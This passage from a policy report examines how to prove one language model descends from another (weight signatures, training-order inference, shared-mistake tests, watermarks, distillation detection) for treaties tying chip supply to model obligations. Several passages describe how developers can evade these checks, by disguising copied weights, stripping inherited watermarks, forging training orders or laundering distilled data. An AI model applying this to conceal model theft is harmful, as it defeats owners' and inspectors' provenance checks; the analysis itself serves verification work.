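The researchers applied the test to 21 open-weight models with the Llama 2 design, which form 210 pairs. They got extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B.

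The test gives an exact p-value only if both models have the same architecture and nobody has rearranged the copy's weights to disguise it. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that doesn't give an exact p-value but still works when the weights have been rearranged or the architecture changed. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had supplied each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. This would matter in a dispute, because a developer could otherwise argue that a model of a different size must be new.

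### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, published a different weight test in August 2026. It relies on the way most language models are built, as a stack of blocks. Each block receives a list of d numbers, calculates a correction and adds the correction to the list. One weight matrix in the block, W_in, expands the list to a longer one, and another, W_out, shrinks it back to d numbers. The score takes four steps:

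1. For each block, multiply the two matrices to get M = W_out × W_in, a grid of d by d numbers.
2. Calculate the average of the numbers on M's diagonal and subtract it from each of them. If the diagonal of a tiny grid held −3 and −5, the average would be −4 and the remainders would be 1 and −1. The numbers off the diagonal stay the same.
3. Treat what remains as one long list, scaled to length 1. This is the block's signature.
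4. Pair up the blocks of the two models, calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of signatures (1 for identical lists, about 0 for unrelated ones) and take the average.

Step 2 makes the score a test of ancestry. Training tends to build up large values along the diagonal of M in every model of this type, so a strong diagonal shows only that a model has been trained. Thakur and Khoury tried to detect ancestry from the diagonal alone and did no better than guessing. The multiplication in step 1 cancels out some rearrangements of the weights that leave a model's behaviour unchanged but distort simpler comparisons.

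They tested the score on 52 pairs of very small networks and on 45 pairs of language models with the GPT-2 design and about 30 million weights each. In both sets, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The table gives the results for the language models.

| Relation to the reference model | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored less precisely (quantized) | 6 | 0.999 |
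| Fine-tuned through a small adapter | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30 to 70 percent of weights removed | 9 | 0.937 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |
| Distilled from the reference model | 3 | 0.002 |

The distilled models started from new random weights and scored no higher on weight tests than unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues likewise define a distilled model as independent of its teacher. A clause that relied only on weight tests would therefore miss distillation.

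A plain comparison of the raw weights also separated both sets perfectly. The new score did better only after the researchers disguised the copies.

They then compared Llama 2-7B with ten public models of the same shape. Its chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, a fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. The seven independently trained models all scored close to zero. Their scores are below 0.00005 according to the paper's text, but its table lists OpenLLaMA-7B at 0.0004, which is still more than 800 times smaller than CodeLlama's score.

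The threshold for calling two models related is the highest score that any known independent model gets against the reference. With n independent models, the test supports a p-value of 1/(n + 1), so Thakur and Khoury, who have seven, can claim only 1/8. The size of the gap in scores is stronger evidence than that figure suggests, but converting it into an error rate would require many more independent models of the same shape.

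### Relatives that are not descendants

An obligation passes only from parent to child. Most scores that compare two models' weights are symmetric, so a high score between an obligated model A and a suspect model B could mean that B came from A, that A came from B, or that both came from some other model C. B inherits A's obligation only in the first case. The third case would be common, since so many new models build on Alibaba's Qwen family. If C is available, an inspector could check whether B contains the changes that A's developer made to C. Dated records of A and B could settle which came first.

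Some measures also reflect a developer's usual design and training choices. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models in three groups: unrelated models, models of different sizes from one series (such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), and models fine-tuned from a common base. The paper measured the overall size of the weight matrices in each layer, from bottom to top, and scored each pair by how closely the two models' profiles correlated. Pairs from one series scored between the other two groups, with similar profiles because the developer had used a similar design and training process.

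Chen and colleagues criticise older weight tests for failing to distinguish same-series pairs from unrelated ones. That failure does little harm when the test is used to decide whether an obligation applies. A company might train a small model on supplied chips and later use the same methods to train a larger one from scratch on other chips. The larger model contains none of the smaller one's weights, so it should count as unrelated. An inspector using the newer score would have to set the threshold for descent above the whole same-series range. This is possible because the score perfectly separated same-series pairs from pairs with a common base.

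### Traces of the training order

Many of the most capable models are closed, so outsiders can only send them questions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model descends from another, with an exact p-value, even with such limited access. A palimpsest is a reused parchment that keeps traces of its older writing. Language models similarly retain traces of everything they trained on, but they fit recent examples slightly better than earlier ones.

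Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. The order in which the parent saw its examples is therefore like a very long random number, and another developer would not reproduce it even with identical data. The test works as follows:

1. The parent's owner takes a random sample of n training examples and notes when each appeared in training.
2. The tester measures how probable the suspect model finds each example.
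3. The tester adjusts each result using an independent model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.
4. The tester calculates the rank correlation r between the adjusted results and the training order.

If the suspect is independent of the parent, r differs from zero only by luck, and the quantity

t = r × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − r²))

follows a known distribution that gives the p-value. The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 in the researchers' tests of unmodified models, so the sample has to be large. With r = 0.01, a sample of 10,000 examples gives t ≈ 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is no evidence at all. A million examples give t ≈ 10 and a p-value of about 10^−23.

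The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers have published the training data in the order it was used. The models had between 1 and 12 billion weights, and the p-value was at most about 10^−8 in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their general language ability. The test also showed that one Pythia model seems to have been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one stated in its documentation (p = 10^−60).

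The method still works if the suspect model returns only its predicted words, without probabilities. Working from already published text is much harder. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of the suspect model's output. Another needs only a few hundred, but the owner must repeat the last part of the parent model's training several times.

The main obstacle is that someone has to reveal the parent's training data, which companies keep secret for commercial and copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. In a dispute between states, a dishonest accuser could also query the suspect model, sort the examples by its results and present that list as the parent's training order. The resulting p-value would be tiny but would not be evidence of descent. To rule this out, the parent's owner would have to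 deposit a hash of the ordered data during training, which the training transcripts described earlier would provide.

### Shared mistakes and shared vocabulary

Other tests need no training data. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) borrow an idea from manuscript scholars, who trace copies of a text through the variants they inherit. For each source model, they pick 40 multiple-choice questions that the model confidently gets wrong, choosing the same answer whatever the order of the options. They also favour wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. They ask the suspected descendant the same questions and count how often it makes the same mistakes.

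They tried this on 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Of the 770 pairs they compared, 98 were related, including some that involved distilled models. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the test caught 87.8 percent of the related pairs, and the best of four rival methods caught 19.4 percent. Much of that gap came from differences in how the models received their questions. When every model got plain prompts, the test caught 89.8 percent and the best rival caught 81.6 percent.

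The one percent false-alarm rate is uncertain because it corresponds to only about seven of the 672 unrelated pairs, and all 770 comparisons reuse the same 14 source models. Zhang and colleagues did not test the score on models whose developers had deliberately changed the answers, and they advise against using it as the only basis for an accusation.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how an innocent developer could come under suspicion. The researchers tested 32 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 250 unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each sentence, they listed the 20 tokens that each model ranked most likely to come next. They then calculated the overlap between two models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number of different tokens across the two lists. If two models share 8 of their 20 tokens, the lists contain 32 different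 tokens and the overlap is 8/32 = 0.25.

| Relationship | Average overlap | Roughly, tokens shared out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.39 | 11 |
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 13 |

Models that shared data but no weights looked more alike than parents and children did. Correcting for shared vocabulary reduced the difference to 0.35 against 0.33 but didn't reverse it. The effect also appeared when different organisations trained models on the same public dataset. Models from two developers who bought or downloaded the same data could therefore look like parent and child.

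A pair of models from the same lineage group scored higher than a pair from different groups about 70 percent of the time when the researchers took the reading halfway through the model, and 90 percent when they took it at the final output. They also tried to identify the base of each of five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by further training published ones. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four. Wu and colleagues recommend the method for narrowing down candidates and generating hypotheses, not as standalone proof.

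### Finding the parent among many candidates

An inspector may not have a particular parent model in mind. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of candidates and measure how far each one's answers are from the suspect model's. If one candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when the remaining candidates are about equally distant.

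The method is designed so that the list contains all the true ancestors at least 95 percent of the time, if the inspector asks enough questions. The researchers used 100,000 prompts on 455 models with between 135 million and 3 billion weights. When a pool of 50 candidates held two true ancestors, the list contained both 96 percent of the time and averaged 2.1 names.

The guarantee limits missed ancestors but does not protect an innocent developer from having a model wrongly listed. If the pool contains no ancestor, the guarantee holds whatever the list contains, because there is no ancestor to miss. In practice the lists were short, and in a balanced trial the method distinguished derived models from clean ones with precision and recall above 97 percent. Qiu and colleagues also showed that methods that test each candidate separately produce more false matches as the pool grows, because each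 comparison is another chance of error.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, also tried to recover the direction of descent. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and its descendants partly inherit the increase. If model B assigns higher probability than model A to the examples from exactly one task, and about the same to those from all the others, A is probably B's parent. If B assigns lower probability to the examples from some task, A has had training that B lacks, so A is probably not an ancestor of B.

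They built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each, starting from models with about 3 or 8 billion weights. Their main method identified the correct parent 74 percent of the time when they had the actual fine-tuning examples, and 56 percent when they had similar examples from the same source. Guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time in a seven-model tree. On the 8-billion-weight trees, the success rate without the actual examples was only 23 percent.

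Those conditions were also favourable because the researchers knew the original model and all the possible tasks, and no member of the family was missing. When they compared the models by their weights, they found every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent. An earlier method, MoTHer, can infer this from the statistical distribution of the weights, but it needs access to all of them.

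### Nineteen correct flags and twenty wrong ones

Suppose a supplier state screens 2,000 foreign models for descendants of one obligated model, and 20 of them really are descendants. Its test detects 95 percent of descendants and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Then

correct flags = 20 × 0.95 = 19

wrong flags = 1,980 × 0.01 ≈ 20.

A flagged model is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, although the test is right about 99 percent of the time. The reason is that innocent models outnumber the descendants by 99 to 1. The same test gives a very different result if descendants are more common among the models screened:

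| Descendants among 2,000 models | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 200 | 190 | 18 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 10 | 99% |

If the supplier has other reasons to suspect a company, such as evidence that someone took a copy of the weights, its case may be closer to the last row than the first. If the supplier suspects the company only because the screening flagged it, the odds that the supplier is wrong are roughly even. A government that publicly accused all 39 developers would make about 20 false accusations, and the real offenders could point to those when denying the charge.

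A follow-up test would remove most of the errors. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first test, one with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly confirm, on average, about 0.2 of the 20 innocent models. Shared training data could mislead two tests based on answers in the same way, so a weight test would be a better follow-up.

Tests with exact p-values avoid much of the problem. At a threshold of 10^−8, a supplier screening 2,000 independent models would expect about 0.00002 false alarms in total. But the p-value is only the probability that an independent model would produce a result at least this strong by chance, not the probability that the developer is innocent. It doesn't account for a mislabelled file, a forged training order or a common ancestor, each of which is far more likely than one in a hundred million.

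### What a treaty body would still need

Tests that compare models' answers work on a commercial chatbot but not on a model that a ministry or company uses only internally. Tests that compare weights need the weight files, which neither developer will want to hand over. The neutral cluster that Shavit proposed for checking training records could also run these tests. Both developers would load their weights onto it, and only the test score would be released.

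Scores that compare two models' weights are symmetric, so they don't show which model came first. An accuser could download a rival's open-weight model, fine-tune it and present the result as the original. The owner of an obligated model would therefore have to deposit the weights, or at least a dated hash of them, when training finished. A fingerprint would take less space than the weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer and takes up less than 0.3 mebibytes. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the fingerprint came from the genuine weights.

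Thakur and Khoury write that their score is "not a legal determination", and nothing in the other studies suggests how high a score should be before a state loses its chip supply. An agreement could set a standard of proof for each consequence. If a test based on a model's answers flagged the model, the supplier might be entitled to ask for training records. Suspending supplies might require showing that the model's weights match a dated reference copy and that a common ancestor doesn't explain the match. If the developer refused access to its weights, the inspectors could take that into account, though the developer might have an innocent reason, such as protecting trade secrets.

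The parties should also choose the test, the threshold and the comparison models before anyone examines the suspect model. Dozens of tests have been published, and an accuser that could run them all would probably find one that supported its claim.

Perfect results on small benchmarks would not be enough to set the threshold. The test raised no false alarms on the 24 unrelated pairs in the 30-million-weight benchmark, but a test that raises false alarms 12 percent of the time would still raise none in 24 independent trials about one time in twenty. To support a claim of at most one false alarm in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 independent comparisons without a false alarm.

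**Tests at frontier scale.** The largest model in any of these results is the 70-billion-weight Miqu, and most are far smaller. The computation would not be the difficulty. For a model with 100 blocks, lists of 16,000 numbers and 50,000 internal units per block, multiplying the matrices for a centered residual signature takes about

2 × 100 × 16,000² × 50,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^15 operations,

which one chip at the speed assumed earlier would finish in under ten seconds. The difficulty is calibration. The score can only compare models with the same number of blocks and the same list length, and there may be no independent frontier models that match the parent in both. The exact test by Zhu and colleagues doesn't need a collection of independent models, because its p-value comes from the random numbering of the parent's own units. It does need a suspect with the same architecture that nobody has disguised.

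A state that expected inspection might try to disguise a copy. In one experiment on very small networks, Thakur and Khoury altered descendants to lower their scores. Lowering the score to the threshold reduced the network's performance by 1.5 percent, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 percent. Nobody knows how much performance a frontier model would lose. If the loss is closer to 1.5 percent, a government might well accept it, and a negative result would then be weak evidence that a developer that had prepared for the test had not copied a model.

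## Do distillation and retraining break the chain?

A developer that wants an obligated model's abilities can distil the model instead of copying its weights and disguising them. Weight tests will then find no relationship between the two models.

### What passes from teacher to student

Distilling a model through an ordinary customer account takes four steps:

1. The developer collects questions, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
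2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out the bad answers. A program can check the result of a mathematics problem, and another model can grade an essay.
4. It trains the student to predict the stored answers one token at a time.

In the last step, the loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 2 percent gives a loss of about 3.9, and if training raises it to 60 percent, the loss falls to about 0.5. Over millions of tokens, the student's output becomes more like the teacher's, including how it works through a problem. The two models can have different architectures, and the student is often much smaller.

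A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities, and not only its text, can copy those too. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, give the usual formula:

loss = (1 − λ) × error on the correct answers + λ × distance from the teacher's probabilities.

At λ = 0 the teacher has no influence, and at λ = 1 the student only imitates it.

The student model learns only from the answers the teacher gives to the questions it is asked. Algebra problems won't teach the student what the teacher knows about chemistry, and the student's developer gets neither the teacher's training data nor its code. In a November 2026 investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, Reuters reported that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need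 for advanced computing power.

But passing on a selected skill can be very cheap. One project in the Reuters investigation, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, started from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take

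6 × 7.2 × 10^10 × 2.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.3 × 10^18 operations,

or about six and a half chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. It takes so little because Alibaba had already done the expensive training.

### Watermarks that survive in the student

A company can mark its model's text by influencing the choice of words. In a common scheme, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, usually depending on the tokens just before, and the model picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on the text picks up some of the same preference. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, the company can test T tokens of the student's output with

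z = (green tokens − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T).

With γ = 0.5 and 5,200 green tokens out of 10,000, z is 4, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. The same 52 percent in a sample of 1,000 gives z ≈ 1.3, which is too low to be good evidence of a watermark.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) named the effect radioactivity. Its experiments showed that watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in models fine-tuned on it, and that detection is difficult in realistic conditions if the text has no watermark.

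How well the trace survives depends on the watermarking rule. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Llama student model on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a watermarked teacher. The table gives median p-values for million-token samples of the student's output, for the green-list scheme and the one Google uses in its Gemini chatbots.

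| Preceding tokens that the rule depends on | Green-list scheme | Google's SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 10^−25,000 | Below 10^−4,000 |
| 1 | Below 10^−2,500 | Below 10^−800 |
| 2 | About 10^−23 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Longer contexts seldom repeat, so the student has little chance to learn which tokens the watermarking rule makes more likely after each one. Pan and colleagues found that a determined developer could remove an inherited watermark and keep most of what the student had learned, so failing to detect a watermark doesn't prove that a student wasn't trained on watermarked outputs.

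Researchers at Meta have since found a stronger test. In Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, the investigator collects the suspect's answers and calculates how the weights of a small, unrelated model would have to shift to make those answers more likely. The investigator does the same with the teacher's text under the real watermark key and under many decoy keys, then subtracts the shifts that ordinary models have in common. If the suspect learned from the watermarked text, what remains should resemble the real key's shift more than the decoys'. With M decoys,

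p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high as the real key) ÷ (M + 1),

so a p-value of 0.001 requires 999 decoys.

The researchers tried this on 1,200 student models they had distilled from one teacher on mathematical reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the test detected 79 percent of them with the easiest watermark setting and 45 percent with the hardest. The older detector found 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Compressing the student or training it further by reinforcement learning didn't hide the signal. Further training on unwatermarked text weakened it in the student's answers, but an inspector with access to the weights could still find it.

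The p-value is valid only if the company chose its key before it saw the suspect model. A company that tried a thousand keys and reported only the best match could incriminate almost any model, so a treaty body would want the company to deposit a hash of its key beforehand.

Even a genuine positive result shows only that the student model was trained on watermarked text. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026. People post this text online, and a developer that scrapes the web will train on some of it even if it has never had a Claude account.

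Developers could also make a teacher model leave a clearer mark on its students. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a stand-in student to predict which of the teacher's words would be easiest to detect after distillation, then make the teacher more likely to produce those words. Detection improved for mathematics, dialogue and code, even when the researchers didn't know the real student's architecture.

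### Finding a teacher without a watermark

Text that a company sold before it began watermarking needs another kind of test. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier model from the same family. For each possible teacher they calculate

score = earlier model's average loss on the teacher's answers − suspect's average loss on them.

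Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers fell from 1.10 in the earlier model to 0.80 in the suspect, and the loss on teacher B's answers fell from 0.70 to 0.60. A is the more likely teacher because the suspect improved by 0.30 on A's answers and by 0.10 on B's. The suspect's loss is lower on B's answers only because they are easier to predict.

The researchers distilled 24 small students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven public models known to have learned from it. In one experiment, the signal appeared after 32 training examples.

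Deciding whether a model had any of the listed teachers is harder than picking the most likely one. When the researchers set the test's threshold using other students of the same teachers, the test was right in 63 of 76 cases. For a teacher not used to set the threshold, it was right in 46 of 76, compared with 38 expected from guessing. When they also removed the true teacher from the list in this second trial, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher of 5 of the 19 students.

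The method also requires access to the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method identified none of the seven public students. Many companies now hide their models' reasoning from customers. A company could still run the test on its own records, but an outside inspector couldn't check the result without access to those records.

The test by Shi and colleagues uses the student's weights and the teacher's outputs, but they tried it only on image classifiers and image generators. With four possible teachers and 100 synthetic images, it identified the correct teacher for about 87 percent of the students. It became unreliable when λ was below one half, because a student could then be as far from its teacher as from an independent model with the same design as the student.

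Looking inside a student model may not help either. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found that 14 models with fewer than 4 billion weights had similar internal arrangements of true and false statements on different subjects. Vicidomini, an independent researcher, had preregistered the hypothesis that a shared history of distillation explained the similarity, but the results didn't support it. Two models trained without a teacher ranked fifth and seventh for agreement with the others, ahead of a distilled Google model and two distilled Llama models.

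This is weak evidence about distillation in general, because it concerns one property of small models. The Llama models are also not a case of distillation alone, because Meta cut them down from a larger model before distilling them, so they inherited weights from it.

Two students of the same teacher can even look as if one was derived from the other. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the closest match to one 14-billion-weight student of DeepSeek-R1 was another R1 student, slightly ahead of the first student's own starting model.

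### The accusations of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had detected and disrupted unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to Feng's December report for Voice of America, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning and linked some of the activity to people with ties to Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes, not distillation.

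The American companies were describing their own customers' behaviour. Rawat and colleagues explain that AI companies mostly detect distillation from request data and network addresses, which outsiders can't examine. Both sides also have a commercial interest in being believed. OpenAI claims only a link to people associated with Moonshot, which doesn't establish that the company trained a model on the results.

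The Reuters review is better evidence that the practice is widespread, because it relies on what Chinese organisations wrote about themselves. Reuters read more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents. Other records describe software that automates the work and specialists who prepare the data.

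None of those examples confirms what Anthropic and OpenAI said about Zhipu and Moonshot, or shows how much American models contributed to Chinese ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

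Tests on the models themselves have added little so far. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom also works at OpenAI, found that DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Their method also ranked OpenAI's o1 among the most likely teachers of R1. They describe these results as preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from each other.

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to such theft. In September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies. According to a US official quoted in The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique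 and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

Distillation itself isn't illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using outputs to train competing models, so a customer that does this may breach its contract. Chinese policy encourages distillation for industry, including in a January 2026 package from eight agencies, but Reuters found no instruction to distil American models.

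### Retraining, merging and publication

Ordinary retraining breaks the chain less than distillation does. Weight tests can still link a descendant to its parent after heavy further training, as they did with Llemma. To remove that link, a developer would have to pay for a full training run from random weights and keep only the old model's contributions to the data, such as graded answers or corrected code.

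Merging combines models of the same architecture, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. Thakur and Khoury treat the result as partly related to each source. Suppose a developer makes a merge M from an obligated model A and a free model B:

M = 0.3A + 0.7B.

Unlike a training run, this has an exact ratio, so it might seem suitable for the proportional counting used for plutonium. But anyone who has M and B and knows the ratio can work backwards:

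A = (M − 0.7B) ÷ 0.3.

Apart from rounding errors, this recovers the whole obligated model. If B is public, handing over the merge is therefore effectively handing over A. If the merge contained only 0.1 percent of A, the same calculation would multiply the rounding errors by 1,000 and probably produce nothing useful. A drafter could treat a merge as fully obligated if A's share is above some small threshold and as free of obligations below it, much like the nuclear test of whether material has become practicably irrecoverable.

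Publishing a model doesn't break the chain of descent, but it lets people with no connection to the supplier build on the model. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than a billion downloads, according to The National Law Review. The UAE built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to a Qwen base. Among national AI projects that start from open models, more than a third use American ones. If someone published an obligated model in breach of an agreement, the supplier could punish the publisher but would still have to deal with thousands of users, many of whom had never heard of the agreement.

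A government can still make a model's ancestry a condition of access to something it controls. South Korea reportedly dropped the company Naver from its national model programme because Naver had relied on pre-trained components that were not its own.

### Do licence conditions survive?

Licences are the only conditions that already travel with published models on a large scale, and developers often loosen or drop them. In 2025, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that as developers fine-tuned each other's models, the licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, often in breach of the parent model's licence. The same year, Jewitt and colleagues found that 35.5 percent of transitions from model to software application dropped restrictive clauses.

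Much of this is probably carelessness, since developers of small fine-tunes seldom read the parent model's licence and are seldom sued. A state would have more power to enforce its terms than a company does, but it would still need to know that the derivative existed.

Meta has changed how its Llama licences treat distillation. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. From Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta allowed this, but developers who distribute a model trained on Llama's outputs, or fine-tuned from Llama, must begin its name with "Llama".

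This is a real but light obligation on a distilled product. It clearly covers the first student model, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that a third party trains on that student's answers. Compliance has been uneven even when a developer discloses the original model. DeepSeek fine-tuned one of its models from Llama 3.1 and named it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which puts the required word "Llama" near the end of the name instead of at the start.

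### Binding nearly everything, or almost nothing

Anyone drafting a clause to cover distilled models would have to decide how far the obligation extends. If it applies to every generation of student models, it will eventually bind almost every new language model, because they are trained on web text, much of which other models wrote. If it stops after the first student, a developer can train a second student on the first one's answers and own it without conditions.

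Three hypothetical companies illustrate the problem. The scraper trains a new model on 10 trillion tokens from the web, including 10 billion that an obligated model wrote and its users posted. The extractor collects 21.5 million tokens directly from the obligated model, as in the Shanghai example, and uses them to fine-tune a free model already trained on 10 trillion tokens. The follower then fine-tunes another free model on the extractor's answers.

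| Rule | Scraper | Extractor | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any descent counts | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Descent stops after one generation | Bound | Bound | Free |
| Bound if 1% of all training tokens came from the obligated model | Free (0.1%) | Free (0.0002%) | Free |
| Liable for knowing extraction | Not liable | Liable | Depends on what it knew |
| Bound if supplied chips did at least 10^25 operations | Depends on its chips | Free, if the original training used other chips | Free, on the same assumption |

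The amount of text used is a poor measure of material contribution, even if a threshold for such contribution sounds reasonable. The scraper used more than 400 times as much obligated text as the extractor but probably gained much less from it, because the extractor chose its questions to teach a particular skill. The 10 percent test in the American weights control, which BIS removed from its regulations in November 2026, would also have missed the extractor.

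A better threshold would be based on how much the student gained from the disputed answers. An inspector could repeat the extractor's fine-tuning without those answers and compare the results, which would take only a few chip-hours. Repeating the scraper's full training run would take far too much compute, but a sensible rule would exempt the scraper anyway. The extractor could object that another teacher's answers would have produced the same gain, and that defence gets stronger as open models improve.

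A test that can recognise a teacher model after 32 examples will also detect contributions that made no practical difference, so detection alone doesn't set the threshold at which obligations carry over.

Liability for knowing extraction depends on the developer's conduct, so it avoids the question of whether one model descends from another. The evidence would be false accounts, bulk queries, internal messages and invoices for data. A developer who unknowingly scraped a model's outputs would not be liable, and nobody would have to prove descent by examining the model alone. Bessent's threatened sanctions work this way because they fall on companies. The industry also seems to find the boundary meaningful. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins.

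This rule is weak once the extraction is over, because the extractor can sell its data or publish its model, and the next developer can say it didn't know where they came from. A clause could make buyers of training data ask about its origin and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, as American chip rules already do for data centres. But the clause would still bind people without attaching conditions to the student model itself, so an innocent company that obtained the model would hold it free of conditions.

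### A student needs chips too

A supplier of chips may not need to prove which model was the teacher, because the condition on the chips applies directly to any student trained on them, in every generation.

One American rule contains something like this. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of H200-class chips to China case by case if the parties gave certain certifications. According to The National Law Review, these included commitments by cloud companies receiving the chips not to transfer model weights trained on them. Such a commitment would cover a distilled student trained on the chips, and nobody would need to investigate its teacher. However, a company's promise is far weaker than an agreement between governments.

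The accused developers do depend on computing power. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November 2026, but a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push it back to early 2027 at best. Moonshot now brings out a major model about every six months, and someone who knows its operations said that gap could grow to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Feng that action against distillation mainly affects the updates between flagships, while limits on computing affect the large initial training runs.

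This means that chip conditions reach new flagships much better than they reach small students. Training a model with 8 billion weights from scratch on a trillion tokens of a teacher's answers takes

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 operations,

which 700 chips would finish in about two days. That is a smaller cluster than the November 2026 rule covers, and the total is about 200 times below the 10^25 threshold used in the table. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such a model would bring in a great many university projects.

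A second gap is that a developer could train the student model on chips that aren't American. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Feng that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on its chips. A condition on American chips would apply to a student trained entirely on Huawei chips only if the agreement also covered models distilled from a teacher subject to the condition.

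Plutonium is easier to track than trained models because each new generation needs a reactor. There are only a few hundred power reactors in the world, a fuel load stays inside for years, and a reactor below a certain size won't run. A supplier therefore gets another chance to attach its conditions whenever someone wants more plutonium, and it usually knows where the reactors are. While a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one reactor at a time, a published model can be used to train any number of student models at once, and fine-tuning has no minimum size comparable to a critical mass.

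A company could buy answers from a broker who claims they came from an open model, then use them to train freely downloaded weights for a few chip-hours on Huawei hardware. Chip conditions wouldn't apply, and tests of the weights would reveal only the model that the company had lawfully downloaded. The supplier would have to show that the company knew the broker's claim was false. The student model would gain only the skills those answers taught. That limit matters a great deal if the worry is general AI progress, but much less if the worry is a narrow and dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in other people's software.
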